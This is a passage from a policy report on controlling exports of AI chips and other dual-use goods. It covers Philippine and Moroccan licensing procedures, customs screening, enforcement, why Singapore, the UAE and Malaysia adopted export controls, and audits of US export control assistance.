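The company first has to register with the Strategic Trade Management Office. It submits a form, its business permits and papers such as the appointment of the employee responsible for compliance. The office has 30 days to decide, and can take another 30 if it needs more information.

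Then the company chooses a type of licence. An individual licence covers one buyer, lasts two years and takes up to 30 days to process. A global licence covers several buyers or countries and lasts five years, but can take 90 days to process. Since our company has several customers, it applies for a global licence. In the worst case, it will wait 150 days from registration to decision, a long time in a business where customers want the newest chips.

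To get a global licence, the company also needs an internal compliance programme, meaning its own rules for screening customers, controlling shipments, training staff and keeping records. The office audits this programme. Meanwhile it starts two reviews of the application itself:

- In the technical review, officers check that the company has classified the servers correctly and that the stated use makes sense. They might ask why a buyer wants 500 AI servers if its building has enough electricity for 20.
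- In the policy review, they screen the buyers and the destination countries, looking for sanctions and other signs of risk.

The officers enter the results in a risk matrix. If the rating is low, they approve the application with standard conditions. A medium rating means special conditions, which for servers might include reporting their location after delivery. If the rating is high, the office convenes advisory sub-committees from several government departments. If it is extreme, the office refuses the licence and refers the case upwards. A company that disagrees has 15 days to ask for reconsideration, and can then appeal to the council of departments and finally to a court.

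Morocco consults its ministries about every application. The foreign trade department has 10 working days to pass the file to a commission, the commission has 30 to give its opinion, and the department has 5 more to notify the applicant, which adds up to nine weeks at most. The commission includes about a dozen bodies, among them the police, customs and the nuclear safety agency. This should make it harder for a bad application to get through, because the police may know something about a buyer that the trade officials don't. But such a system would be difficult to run in a large trading hub, where the commission might face thousands of applications a year. The Philippine approach scales better, although it relies on the first officer to recognise a risky buyer.

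Donors can teach officers to classify goods and screen buyers. The EU programme also trains local trainers so the course can continue after the visiting trainers leave. The host government has to pay the officers' salaries and give them the authority to refuse a licence to a well-connected company.

### What the licensing record contains

The United States has funded a licensing database called Tracker for partner governments. Detailed public descriptions of its data fields are hard to find, but the paperwork for a licence application shows roughly what any such database has to hold. According to Michel and colleagues, an application includes a description of the goods, the quantity, commercial documents and an assurance from the end user about how the goods will be used. The licensing office adds the type of licence, its conditions and expiry date, and whether the licence was approved, refused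 or revoked.

A licensing database is a good start for a chip record, but it records only permissions. If a company gets a licence for 400 servers and ships 250, the database will still show 400. Officials also need a way to find out how many servers actually left the country.

Serbia's 2005 law required a company to tell the ministry in writing about each transaction under its licence, and to return the licence if it expired or went unused. The ministry could also demand a certificate from the authorities in the destination country confirming that the goods had arrived. For AI chips, this would help officials match chips leaving one country with chips arriving in another, but it wouldn't show where the chips were a month later.

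Officials also have to be careful about what their data measures. The Philippine figures for exports of strategic goods were $3.6 million in 2020, $4.5 billion in 2021 and $13.9 billion in 2022. The manual presents this as a sharp increase in trade under the new system, but trade is unlikely to have grown more than a thousandfold in one year, especially as the country was already a major electronics exporter. Companies had probably only just started to apply for licences in 2020, unless "million" is a misprint. Similarly, the number of chips in a new record would probably rise in the first few years partly because more owners were reporting them.

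### One suspicious consignment through customs

Customs has to find the shipments whose senders never applied for a licence.

Suppose a freight company notifies customs a day before departure that it is shipping ten crates of "computer parts" by air to a trading firm in Hong Kong. The customs computer compares the declaration with a set of risk rules. One rule might flag electronics worth far more per kilogram than ordinary computer parts, and another might flag buyers that have never imported anything before. This shipment matches both rules, so the computer selects it for a document check.

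An officer compares the declaration with the invoice and the air waybill, the airline's transport document. The invoice is for $3 million, or $300,000 a crate, which is a lot for computer parts but plausible for AI servers. The file contains no export licence. The officer orders an inspection, and a colleague opens a crate, photographs the label and counts the chips. If neither can tell whether the model is on the control list, they need to be able to call specialists who can identify the goods. The manual calls this technical reachback. Customs then holds the shipment while the licensing office confirms that the goods needed a licence.

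The shipment could get through at any of these steps. Without the advance data, officers might not have time to check it before the flight leaves. If the smuggler declares a value of $30,000, the price rule won't flag it. An inspector who has never seen an AI server might believe it is an ordinary server. Even a well-trained inspector will release it if nobody has told customs about a new licence requirement, which is why Michel and colleagues want licensing authorities to pass on such changes without delay.

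Choosing good risk rules is hard because smuggled shipments are rare. Suppose 10,000 consignments of electronics leave an airport in a month, and 10 contain smuggled AI servers. A rule that catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags only 2 percent of the others would be very good by most standards, but it would still select about 208 consignments, of which 200 would be legitimate. Each of those 200 inspections would delay a legitimate company, and a hub that competes on speed won't tolerate many such delays. Officers can narrow the rule as they learn from inspections, but only if they record the searches that find nothing as well as those that find smuggled goods.

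Donors mostly help with recognizing controlled goods and with procedure. The EU programme draws on World Customs Organization guidance where appropriate. The Philippine office has built an online course with a module that teaches frontline officers to identify controlled goods. The training matters because classification is one of the main difficulties for customs, and officers often need an answer quickly.

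Some of the older equipment will be less useful for tracking chips. Serbian customs and border police have detectors that pick up radiation from radioactive material through its packaging, but an AI server switched off in a crate gives off no such signal. An X-ray scanner can show that a crate contains electronics, but officers may need training, or may have to open the server, to identify the chips inside. A donor would probably do better to pay for data analysis and training than for another detector at the port.

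The host government must do the rest by requiring carriers to send their data early enough, giving customs the legal power to hold a shipment, and keeping trained officers in their posts long enough to use what they have learned.

### From seizure to court

Most customs services can seize goods but can't investigate the people behind them, according to Michel and colleagues. Someone else has to find out who ordered the servers, who paid and whether there were earlier shipments.

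In the Philippines, the licensing office can respond to lesser violations with a warning, a fine or the loss of a licence, and it is more lenient with companies that report their own mistakes. If it finds evidence of a crime, it can hand the case to customs, the coast guard, the police or the National Bureau of Investigation. That agency then refers the case to the Department of Justice, where a prosecutor decides whether to take it to court. At least three bodies therefore handle a criminal case before it reaches court, and a mistake by the licensing office, such as losing a crate's original label, may ruin the prosecutor's case.

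A chip case would also need evidence from abroad, since the buyer's bank records might be in Hong Kong and the seller's emails in Singapore. The Philippine law lets the Department of Justice exchange legal assistance with other countries and makes these offences extraditable under the country's existing treaties. Donors can have customs officers and prosecutors work through a mock case together, but they can't make a foreign bank hand over records or a prosecutor choose an export control case over a murder case.

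Morocco's law sets fines of 500,000 to 5 million dirhams (very roughly $50,000 to $500,000) for exporting without a licence. The maximum fine is less than the price of two of the servers in the example above, so a large smuggler could treat it as a business expense. But the authorities can also seize the goods, which the state keeps after a conviction, and losing $3 million worth of servers is a much stronger deterrent than the fine.

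The Moroccan and Philippine chapters describe these powers but not cases in which officials used them, so it is difficult to judge how well enforcement works.

### Companies

A licensing office depends heavily on companies to report what they are selling. Many don't know that they trade in controlled goods, so one of the first tasks is to find these companies. According to the European Union, Thailand has identified its traders in dual-use goods during the current EU project. Such a list would also be valuable for a chip record, because officials would know which importers and resellers to ask.

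From 2019 until the manual appeared, the Philippine office issued or amended 27 circulars to help companies comply. It also holds public meetings, surveys companies about its procedures and publishes guides to the warning signs of a bad customer. Morocco has been more cautious. It doesn't require internal compliance programmes, because the officials in charge thought they shouldn't be imposed on companies at the start.

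Companies have a practical reason to cooperate. In the Philippines, a firm with a good compliance programme can get a global licence, so it doesn't have to apply again for each customer. A government could similarly offer quicker import licences to data centre operators that keep good records of their chips.

### How long it took the Philippines

The Philippines took about 15 years to get from the first consultations to the first export licences, even with help from the EU programme, EXBS and Japan's trade ministry.

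| Period | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Government agencies begin consultations on a law |
| 2009–2013 | Legislators file bills in three successive Congresses; the second attempt reaches an impasse |
| January 2015 | The president's legislative office completes a compromise bill |
| November 2015 | The bill becomes law |
| 2016–August 2017 | A committee writes the detailed rules and control list, and a council of departments approves them |
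| September 2018 | The government publishes the rules and list |
| 2020 | Export licensing begins |
| 2024 | Planned start for transit and transshipment |
| 2025 | Planned start for re-export and reassignment |
| 2026 | Planned start for brokering and other services |
| 2028 | Planned start for imports |

The longest delay was the ten years it took to pass a law. The political impasse ended only after the president's legislative office brought the departments together to agree on a single text. The council approved the rules in August 2017, but it took another year to collect the signatures of 14 cabinet members, some of whom worried about overlaps with their own departments' powers.

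Drafting the rules was comparatively quick. The committee spent nearly two years on them, modeled them on the systems of the EU, Japan, Singapore, Malaysia and others, and took most of the control list from the EU. Donors can save the most time on drafting, but it took only a small part of the total time.

Morocco's experience was similar. It set up a commission to work on its system in 2010 and adopted its law in November 2020. When the manual came out in 2024, the commission was still drawing up the control list. Companies need that list to know which goods the law covers. The European Union has since reported that Morocco has finished its legal framework and is applying it.

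Other countries may not need 15 years. The Philippines started with no general law on dual-use trade, whereas Singapore and Malaysia already have licensing systems they could add to. A government under pressure from a major supplier may also act faster than one responding to a UN resolution. But a country that introduced controls in the same order as the Philippines could be late to track chips. The Philippine office phased in its controls to give companies time to adapt, and it started with exports, which other countries care about most. The controls that would let it see which chips had arrived and who held them came later, with reassignment due in 2025 and imports in 2028, thirteen years after the law passed.

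## Why did earlier trading hubs adopt export controls?

Singapore passed its export control law in 2002, within about a month of introducing the bill, while the Philippines took ten years to pass its own. The United Arab Emirates passed a law in 2007 and Malaysia in 2010. Singapore, the Emirates and Malaysia all make money by moving other countries' goods, so they had reason to fear that controls would drive shippers to a rival port.

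There are three main explanations for why earlier trading hubs adopted export controls despite having reasons not to. They may have feared losing access to US technology, feared that smuggling scandals would hurt their reputation as safe places to trade, or gained the ability to run controls through foreign assistance. The threat of losing access best explains when the UAE passed its law, but it explains much less about Singapore and did not give the UAE a working licensing system.

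### The US initiative of 2002

In spring 2002 the US commerce secretary told Under Secretary Kenneth Juster to design an initiative on trade through hubs, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Notable Events and Accomplishments*. This became the Transshipment Country Export Control Initiative (TECI). US officials would help hub governments strengthen their controls and would ask freight companies to help prevent illicit shipments. BIS ran the initiative, and EXBS sponsored several of the workshops. By October 2003 BIS had held talks with nine hubs.

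Juster said TECI would focus on major commercial hubs that were close to countries of concern and had "expressed a strong desire" to work with the United States, FreightWaves reported in October 2002. The last condition makes the results hard to interpret, because if the US chose hubs that were already willing to act, some would probably have passed laws without the initiative.

Early work included a December 2002 conference in Bangkok, which brought together officials from every major transshipment country in East and Southeast Asia and representatives of more than 30 companies and trade associations, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce (2002). BIS also posted export control attachés to Abu Dhabi in 2002 and Hong Kong in 2004.

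BIS policed the same hubs it was helping. In spring 2003 it started an enforcement project aimed at shipments to hubs and added companies from Singapore, Hong Kong and Malaysia to its Unverified List, a public list of foreign buyers that US officials had been unable to check. A hub government could therefore see what might happen to its companies if it declined the help.

### Singapore acted before the scandal

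Juster visited Singapore in October 2002, the same month the government introduced its Strategic Goods (Control) Bill. The bill became law in November and took effect in January 2003. TECI was only a few months old when the bill was introduced, so the government had probably started drafting it before the initiative could have had much influence. The Commerce Department's log lists no legal workshop for Singapore before the law passed. The help it lists came later, with a seminar for companies in June 2003 and a policy exchange on licensing and enforcement in September 2004.

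Singapore also adopted its law almost a year before the exposure of the nuclear smuggling network that embarrassed Dubai and Malaysia, and 17 months before Resolution 1540, so neither can explain it. More plausible reasons are American fears about terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the free trade agreement that Singapore was negotiating with the United States, signed in May 2003. The evidence that the trade agreement was a motive is circumstantial, but the US did link free trade agreements to export controls elsewhere. In 2004, Commerce officials joined talks with Panama on the "secure trade" aspects of a proposed free trade agreement.

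Singapore's first control list was also limited. In 2007 a US official told Emirati lawyers that Singapore would add more than 1,000 items in January 2008, including goods from the international lists for missile technology and from the Wassenaar Arrangement. So for its first five years, the law that other hubs regarded as a model did not cover many of the goods smugglers wanted.

### The UAE before 2007

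Smugglers had used Dubai for decades. The Wisconsin Project's *United Arab Emirates Transshipment Chronology* records that in 1982 a West German trader sent 70 tons of heavy water, which some nuclear reactors need, from China to Dubai. Sixty tons went on to India and ten to Argentina. The case that drew the most attention came in October 2003, when authorities seized five containers of uranium centrifuge parts that had passed through Dubai on their way to Libya. The sender was B.S.A. Tahir, an associate of A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who ran a network selling nuclear technology.

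*Strategic Trade Controls in the United Arab Emirates* (Dunne, 2012) gives several reasons why Dubai suited this trade. It had the dominant port in the region and long-standing links with Iran. Foreigners could easily set up companies in its free trade zones, and the UAE had no law on dual-use goods. Dunne, a former head of counterproliferation policy at the British customs service, is more sympathetic to the UAE than most American officials were. He points out that few states had comprehensive controls before Resolution 1540.

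The United States offered help with the missing law soon after the seizure. BIS held a legal forum in Abu Dhabi in December 2003, supplied material for a draft law in January 2004, and ran another legal forum and two workshops on control lists by April 2005. In December 2004 the UAE told the United Nations that it expected to finish its draft "in the very near future", but it took almost three more years. The UAE had model texts to work from, so something else must have caused the delay.

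A dispute in 2006 shows why the Americans grew impatient. They asked the UAE to inspect a container bound for Iran that they suspected held American aluminium sheet. The metal wasn't on any international control list, and Emirati officials said they had no grounds to search goods in transit. After a second request, the officials suggested that the US Navy could intercept the ship in the Gulf, and that a Security Council resolution would give every port a reason to take such containers off ships. Dunne thinks the Americans were trying to make the UAE enforce American rules, but the dispute also shows that the UAE lacked clear powers of its own.

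### The 2007 threat

On 26 February 2007, BIS published *Country Group C*, a notice that it was considering a new category for "Destinations of Diversion Concern". The criteria included the volume of goods passing through a country, inadequate export controls, a demonstrated inability to stop diversion, and a government unwilling or unable to help the US intercept shipments. The category was for countries whose governments were not themselves involved in the diversion.

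A country in the group would have found it harder to buy American technology. Sellers might have needed licences for more goods and waited longer for approval while officials made extra checks on buyers. BIS also warned that it might approve fewer applications. The restrictions would have affected honest traders as well as smugglers because they would have applied to the destination rather than to particular companies.

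The UAE was the obvious target, though BIS didn't name a country. In a speech, Chris Padilla, the Commerce official who signed the notice, accused the UAE's government of an "alarming lack of export oversight", according to Business Recorder's *UAE tightens control on export of military goods*. On 12 March, the last day for comments, the UAE's economy minister announced that her government was approving a law it had written with the Commerce Department, and said she was "very confident" of staying out of Group C, as Inside Trade's *UAE Develops Export Control Law In Joint Effort With U.S* (2007) reported. The UAE's president issued the law on 31 August, about six months after the notice. BIS does not appear to have put any country in Group C.

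The threat probably sped up a law that the UAE was already preparing, although Dunne writes that the notice is widely considered the tipping point, and the timing supports this. Emirati drafters had begun about three years earlier, and by mid-February, before the notice came out, the UAE had set up a committee to oversee export controls. In December 2006, the Security Council had also ordered all states to stop supplying Iran's nuclear and missile programmes, which gave the UAE another reason to want legal powers over exports.

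The UAE government also had a strong reason to delay. Iran took 17 percent of the UAE's re-exports in 2010, and after the law passed, an Iranian newspaper warned that the UAE would not be able to repeat its boom years, according to Export Law Blog's *UAE Responds to U.S. Pressure and Adopts Export Laws*. The threat from Washington had to outweigh the risk of losing this trade.

### A law without a licensing system

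In September 2007 an American team held a two-day workshop for the UAE officials responsible for the new law. *Successful US-UAE Legal/Regulatory Workshop* (2007), a cable from the U.S. Embassy in Abu Dhabi to Washington, reports that the drafters had modelled the law's strategic goods section on Singapore's law because they saw both countries as regional trading hubs. American workshops had helped their deliberations, but many of their questions were basic, including how to structure a licensing system. They seemed shocked by the number of licences the US issues each year, and worried that they had too few technical experts to review applications.

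These worries were justified. The UAE didn't designate a licensing authority until April 2009, about twenty months after it passed the law. In March 2012 Dunne reported that it still had no system for licence applications, had not adopted the detailed regulations that the law required, and had not formally published a control list. One of the law's drafters had told the Americans in 2007 that the UAE had published Singapore's list, but Dunne found that the law referred to an annexed table that was missing. A trader who wanted to comply would have had trouble finding out which goods needed a licence or how to get one.

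The UAE amended its export control law in 14 places within about a year, which suggests to Dunne that the government may have rushed the first version to relieve American pressure. The controls were also harder to implement because each of the seven emirates had its own customs administration, and they used different systems for export declarations.

The UAE was also trying to build a more ambitious system than the standard model. Officials were considering import licences for dual-use goods, because most of the risky goods in the UAE came from abroad and were only passing through. They also wanted to connect customs declarations, licences and company registrations in one system, which no other state had done. Dunne noticed that a licensed importer could still pass the goods to another company inside the country, and concluded that the UAE would also need some control on internal transfers.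 In-country transfers of AI servers now present the same problem.

The UAE government acted against smugglers, but mostly under other laws. It could cancel a foreigner's visa or withdraw a company's licence to operate. Dunne found that the authorities also used laws on money laundering and terrorist finance to close 41 bank accounts connected to people and companies on a UN sanctions list. Newspapers had misreported this in 2010 as the shutdown of more than 40 companies for illegal dealings in dual-use equipment and money laundering. The closures showed that the UAE could act firmly when it chose to, but not that its export control law worked.

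In Dunne's view, the UAE's interest in nuclear power moved the licensing system forward. In April 2008 the UAE announced that it might build reactors and promised the highest standards of nonproliferation. It needed foreign governments to believe that equipment for its reactors wouldn't end up in weapons programmes in neighbouring states. This gave it a reason to improve the system after the threat of Group C had passed. Progress was still slow. The UAE replaced the 2007 law in 2021, and its current detailed procedures date from 2024, according to ATB Legal's *UAE Sanctions and Export Controls*.

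### Malaysia took longer but was better prepared

The centrifuge parts seized on their way to Libya in 2003 came from a Malaysian factory, and Tahir worked from Malaysia as well as Dubai. The scandal therefore exposed Malaysia as much as the UAE, yet Malaysia took more than six years to pass an export control law.

The United States tried to persuade Malaysia to adopt export controls. In October 2005, BIS officials held an "executive exchange" in Kuala Lumpur and recorded its purpose as obtaining a political commitment to an export control system. This implies that they thought Malaysia lacked political commitment more than expertise.

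Smuggling may have made Malaysia's decision to adopt export controls more urgent. According to NTI, a Washington nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, smugglers used Malaysian ports noticeably more after Dubai tightened its controls under foreign pressure. This suggests that some smuggling moved from Dubai to Malaysia.

Malaysia's parliament took up an export control law in early April 2010, just before President Obama's Nuclear Security Summit in Washington. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Malaysia Finally Adopts National Export Controls* argued that Malaysia had avoided embarrassment at the summit. Arms Control Wonk (2010) noted that the government denied any connection. A minister said he hoped the law would keep smugglers from exploiting Malaysian exporters and reaffirm the country's support for nonproliferation. The trade ministry's *Strategic Trade Act 2010*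 says Resolution 1540 obliged Malaysia to act.

The summit at least partly explains why Malaysia acted in 2010. The resolution doesn't, because it was almost six years old by then. Najib Razak had become prime minister a year earlier and wanted better relations with Washington. He represented Malaysia at the summit and could bring a new law with him. It is hard to prove that he hurried the law for this reason, but the timing is difficult to explain otherwise.

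News reports in April 2010 already described Malaysia's export control law as passed, but *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, an article by the Malaysian lawyer Hamzah, dates it to 6 May. The law came into force on 1 January 2011 together with five sets of subsidiary rules. Malaysia therefore had detailed rules within eight months, whereas the UAE still lacked such rules after more than four years. Malaysia may have been faster because it had more time to prepare, or because it didn't have to reconcile seven customs administrations.

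Malaysia's 2010 strategic trade law set prison terms of at least five years and million-dollar fines, and smugglers whose actions caused deaths could face execution, according to the Project 2049 Institute's *Malaysia Still Unclear About Nuclear* (2010). Project 2049 said these penalties covered imports as well as exports, but the long title of the Parliament of Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010) mentions only export, transhipment, transit and brokering. Malaysia's 2025 permit rule for AI chips is based on this law.

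In 2021 American officials joined a celebration of the law's tenth anniversary, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (2021), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, called Malaysia a regional champion of these controls. This is weak evidence about enforcement because the agency was praising a partner. Prosecutions are harder to trace than laws in all three countries, and severe maximum sentences are little evidence of how often anyone is prosecuted.

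### The 2010 Iran sanctions law

On 1 July 2010 the idea behind Group C became part of American law, although only for goods that reached Iran. The procedure, in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, had several steps:

1. The Director of National Intelligence had 180 days to list the countries whose governments he believed were allowing sensitive goods to pass through to Iran. He then had to update the list at least once a year.
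2. If the president found that a government allowed "substantial" diversion, he had to designate the country as a Destination of Diversion Concern and report to Congress which goods were involved.
3. Within 45 days of the report, he had to require licences for exports of those goods to the country, and officials would presume that they should refuse each application.
4. He could delay this for 12 months if the country was building or strengthening its export controls, intercepting shipments and enforcing UN resolutions on Iran.
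5. The designation would end once he certified that the country had strengthened its controls enough.

The penalty was harsher than anything BIS had proposed in 2007, since a presumption of refusal is close to a ban. But it applied only to the goods being diverted, and a hub could see how to avoid the penalty or have it lifted. The 2007 notice was vaguer about which goods would be affected and what a hub had to do. A government that doesn't know what would satisfy the United States may do something visible instead, such as passing a law quickly.

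No president seems to have used the power. The reports to Congress could be secret, but exporters would have had to know about a new licence requirement. The threat may still have influenced governments. Malaysia's law came first, so the threat can't have caused it, but Congress had been debating the bill since 2009 and Malaysian officials could have known about it.

### Threat, reputation or capacity?

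Michel and colleagues group the reasons for adopting export controls into legal and political commitments, security incentives, and trade and geopolitical incentives. Political scientists have added domestic reasons, such as a change of leader. These reasons are hard to separate statistically because there are few large hubs, and the United States usually applied pressure and offered help in the same years. The order of events in each country is better evidence, though it can't settle the question.

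The UAE is the best evidence that threatening a hub's access to technology can lead it to adopt export controls. It received help for years without passing a law, then passed one six months after a specific threat. But the threat produced only what the Americans could easily check. They could read a law in a week, but would need years to find out whether licensing officers were doing their jobs. The prospect of getting nuclear technology did more to improve the control system itself, perhaps because reactors take many years to build and the UAE would need its suppliers' trust throughout.

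Reputation mattered to all three governments, and they said so. The UAE's embassy in Washington still advertises the 2007 law as stringent in *Export Control & Combating Terrorist Financing*. But a bad reputation alone seems to be a weak motive, since the UAE waited nearly four years after the Libya seizure to act and Malaysia more than six. A hub that becomes stricter may also lose customers who like it because officials ask few questions. Reputation becomes a stronger motive when a supplier country uses it to decide who gets licences, as BIS proposed to do with Group C.

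Assistance poorly explains when hubs adopted export controls. GAO listed seven of its 13 transshipment countries as EXBS partners in 2012. Of these, Singapore passed its law in 2002, the UAE in 2007, Malaysia in 2010 and the Philippines in 2015. Thailand hosted the Bangkok conference in 2002 and started expert exchanges with the US in 2004, but it had no dedicated law until 2019. If assistance had been decisive, these dates should have been closer together.

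Help seems to have mattered more once a government had decided to act. The EU organized one visit to the UAE in 2006 and one study trip in 2008, then did almost nothing until September 2010. In 2011 it held four major events. Dunne attributes the increase partly to the creation of an executive office for export controls in 2009, which gave the EU a permanent partner. The UAE still had to pay its own licensing officers, which can be expensive. Britain spent about €10 million on its licensing staff in 2010.

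The UAE also wanted help that the programs weren't set up to give. At the 2007 workshop, its officials asked for advance notice of goods that the US had licensed for export to the UAE, transit through it, or re-export from it. The American team took the request back to Washington. The UAE asked European governments for similar information, but in late 2011 none of them was sharing it regularly. The request was reasonable for a country that trades goods it doesn't make, because with advance notice its officers could have looked for a particular shipment instead of guessing which of thousands of containers to open.

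In July 2026 the United States eased its export controls on the UAE, which it had threatened to tighten in 2007. Freifeld reported for Reuters that the Emirati government and approved companies can now get AI chips without a licence. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS attributed the change to the country's status as a major defence partner and its support for American security interests, including a military operation. Better Emirati export controls may have helped, but other hubs can't assume that adopting the same controls would get them the same access.

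## Has export control assistance reduced diversion?

It is hard to tell whether assistance has reduced diversion, because the programs have mostly measured other things. Assistance can lead a government to pass a law and open a licensing office. Officials can then enforce the law by refusing licences, stopping shipments and prosecuting smugglers. If enforcement works, fewer goods should reach unauthorised buyers. But a country can complete one of these steps without the next. The UAE passed its law in 2007 and still had no system for licence applications in 2012. Customs officers can also seize more goods without catching a larger share of what smugglers send.

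Many countries that received export control assistance have passed export control laws. There is some evidence that a few enforced them, but hardly any evidence that the assistance reduced diversion. The best recent test is trade with Russia since 2022. Sensitive goods reached Russia through several countries that had received assistance for years, and the sharpest documented drop in these shipments came after the United States threatened sanctions.

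### The "Effective" rating and the twelve graduates

In 2004 the White House budget office rated EXBS "Effective", its highest rating for federal programs. EXBS scored 100 percent for its purpose, planning and management, and 80 percent for its results. The main measure of results was the number of countries whose export controls met international standards. The University of Georgia center whose findings fed into EXBS's country plans also judged which countries met those standards.

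EXBS aimed to more than double its total of graduate countries between fiscal 2004 and 2006, and beat that target, going from three to nine. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic were the first three, followed by Bulgaria and Romania in 2005 and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia in 2006. Cyprus, Malta and Slovakia brought the total to twelve in fiscal 2007.

These are the same twelve countries that joined the EU in 2004 and 2007. EU members have to apply the EU's dual-use regulation, so all twelve would have needed a licensing office and the EU control list even without EXBS. American help may still have left them better prepared, since joining the EU doesn't include training customs officers to recognise centrifuge parts. But the number of graduates doesn't show how much of their progress was due to EXBS and how much to joining the EU. Countries with no prospect of joining the EU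 would have been a much better test, but none of them had graduated.

The budget office also credited EXBS with substantial progress towards international standards in countries that hadn't graduated, including the UAE, Thailand and Kyrgyzstan. The UAE didn't pass an export control law for another three years, and Thailand had no dedicated law for another fifteen, so the office apparently didn't require a law to count progress as substantial.

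### The 2007 audit

GAO, Congress's audit agency, examined US assistance to seven countries where A.Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network had reportedly operated, including Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE. It concluded in *Nonproliferation* (2007) that the effect of the assistance was uncertain.

Part of the problem was missing data. The State Department had received assessments for only 34 of the 56 countries that got EXBS money between 2003 and 2006. Its officials said none of these assessments contained baseline data, although the budget office had said the Georgia assessments provided a baseline. For Turkey and the UAE, a contractor gave the State Department its conclusions but not the underlying data, because the contract didn't require it. Without a baseline, an assessor can judge a licensing office mediocre but can't tell whether it has improved. The assessments also didn't cover whether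 American training had helped fix the weaknesses they described.

The State Department objected that it also used embassy reporting, intelligence and other agencies' assessments. Those sources are a reasonable basis for planning courses, but they don't show what the courses achieved.

The Energy Department ran a smaller program and kept better records, with annual assessments that included baselines. Even so, officials from both departments told GAO that they couldn't systematically show that their help had caused improvements, because foreign governments make their own decisions about laws. They could only point to changes that followed the help. Pakistan passed a law in 2004 and expanded its control list in 2006, and Singapore extended its list to cover everything on the international lists. Of these examples, the only one about enforcement reached the auditors third-hand. It was South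 Korea's report that American training had led to several high-level investigations of illegal transfers.

The assistance probably didn't have a large effect in these countries. The seven shared about $9 million over four years, or roughly $320,000 per country per year. The $9 million was about 4 percent of the $234 million the United States spent on export control assistance in that period, most of which went to countries where the Khan network was not reported to have operated.

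### End-use checks in 13 transshipment countries

GAO's 2012 study came closer to measuring diversion because it looked at where goods had ended up. The auditors analysed US licence applications and end-use checks for fiscal 2008 to 2010 and visited Hong Kong, Singapore and the UAE. They chose the 13 countries using signs of risk such as busy ports and local companies on US blacklists. The 13 included Cyprus and Malta, so GAO still considered them possible diversion routes after they had graduated from EXBS.

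The Commerce Department received 63,304 licence applications in those three years, 31 percent of them for exports to the 13 countries. It approved 84 percent of these, refused 1 percent and returned the rest without a decision. Licensing could still have been useful despite the low refusal rate, because smugglers seldom apply and applicants can withdraw when officials start asking questions.

The end-use checks had much worse results. Commerce completed 804 checks in the 13 countries, and a third were unfavourable. Hong Kong, Singapore and the UAE accounted for about 36 percent of Commerce's checks worldwide but nearly 62 percent of the unfavourable results. Singapore and the UAE were both EXBS partners and had export control laws by then. But because Commerce chose whom to check, these figures can't show whether diversion was falling.

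Unlicensed exports accounted for about 94 percent of unfavourable results (223 of 238 unfavourable checks after shipment), and their share rose from 88 percent in 2008 to 97 percent in 2010. This does not by itself show that unlicensed goods are riskier, because most of the checks were on unlicensed goods. GAO's other figures imply that Commerce made about 640 such checks in the 13 countries, probably 70 percent or more of all its checks there. Unlicensed exports would therefore have produced most of the unfavourable results even if they had been no riskier than licensed ones.

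Officials found many bad buyers when they checked exports that no government had reviewed. About a third of the 640 checks had an unfavourable result, which is high even for a targeted sample.

Commerce officials said that some integrated circuits needed a licence for China but not for Hong Kong, so smugglers could have them shipped to Hong Kong legally and then send them on. Only the second shipment broke the law, and American officials had no licence application from which to learn about it. The same was largely true of AI chips bound for Malaysia until the US rule of November 2026. A licensing office in the hub could review the second shipment if the goods were on its control list and the seller applied for a licence.

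The study did not test whether EXBS had helped. Seven of the 13 countries were partners, but the auditors did not compare them with the other six. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret, because the State Department chooses EXBS partners partly for their risk of diversion. If partners had more unfavourable checks, it could simply mean that the department had chosen high-risk countries.

The American side had gaps too. Under Commerce's guidance, any company with an unfavourable check should go on an internal watch list. GAO picked 26 such checks and couldn't confirm that Commerce had added the companies involved.

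### Later reviews

Most of the later American reviews, including three by the State Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG), were about management. The State Department OIG's *Inspection of the Bureau of Nonproliferation* (2004) found that the EXBS office had 13 staff to manage $36 million and was losing good people to other offices. Ten years later, the first recommendation in its *Inspection of the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation* was to set up a comptroller's office to oversee the bureau's aid money. The State Department OIG (2026) evaluated security assistance in Mexico, including EXBS, for the risk of fraud. These are sensible things to inspect, but an honest and well-staffed program can still have no effect on smuggling.

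A 2024 State Department OIG audit examined more than $82 million in awards for Ukraine and its neighbours, managed in 2022 by the bureau that then ran EXBS. The bureau required recipients to certify that equipment had arrived and to report on its use, but its staff couldn't travel to verify these claims. The inspectors also found that progress reports didn't compare the projects' results with their objectives. Verifying where equipment went and how it was used is much the same task that the department wants other governments to carry out for dual-use goods.

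The European Union lists Morocco's legal framework, Thailand's survey of traders and an updated law in Moldova among the achievements of its current worldwide project. It also says that all ASEAN members are now working on frameworks for dual-use trade. These are legal and administrative results, reported by the donor. The list has no figures for licences refused, shipments stopped or goods diverted, and no independent evaluation of the project's effect on diversion appears to be public.

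*The Peddling Peril Index for 2023/2024*, an outside index from the Institute for Science and International Security, ranks countries by their strategic trade controls. Its five groups of criteria cover international commitments, legislation, the ability to monitor and detect strategic trade, the ability to prevent the financing of proliferation, and the adequacy of enforcement. The index adds up weighted scores to rank countries overall and within three tiers.

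The index is useful for finding weak points, since a country may score well on legislation and badly on enforcement. It is less useful for judging whether assistance reduces diversion, because a donor that helps a government pass a law can directly raise the country's legislation score, and with it the total, even if just as many goods are diverted. To test whether better scores mean less diversion, researchers would have to compare them with outside evidence, such as trade data.

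### Trade with Russia since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made such a comparison possible. The United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore and others restricted sales to Russia of goods its arms industry needed. The US, EU, UK and Japan agreed on a common list of 50 types of high-priority goods, from integrated circuits to bearings and machine tools. Customs statistics identify goods by code, so analysts can track these types through countries that didn't join the restrictions.

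The restrictions had a large effect. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), a study from the Kyiv School of Economics' research institute, found that the value of Russia's reported imports of priority goods had fallen by more than half for an extended period. About 75 percent of what remained came from China. The quantity probably fell further than the value, because *Russia Pays China a Growing Premium for War-Critical Technology* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) found that Chinese suppliers charged Russia a rising premium.

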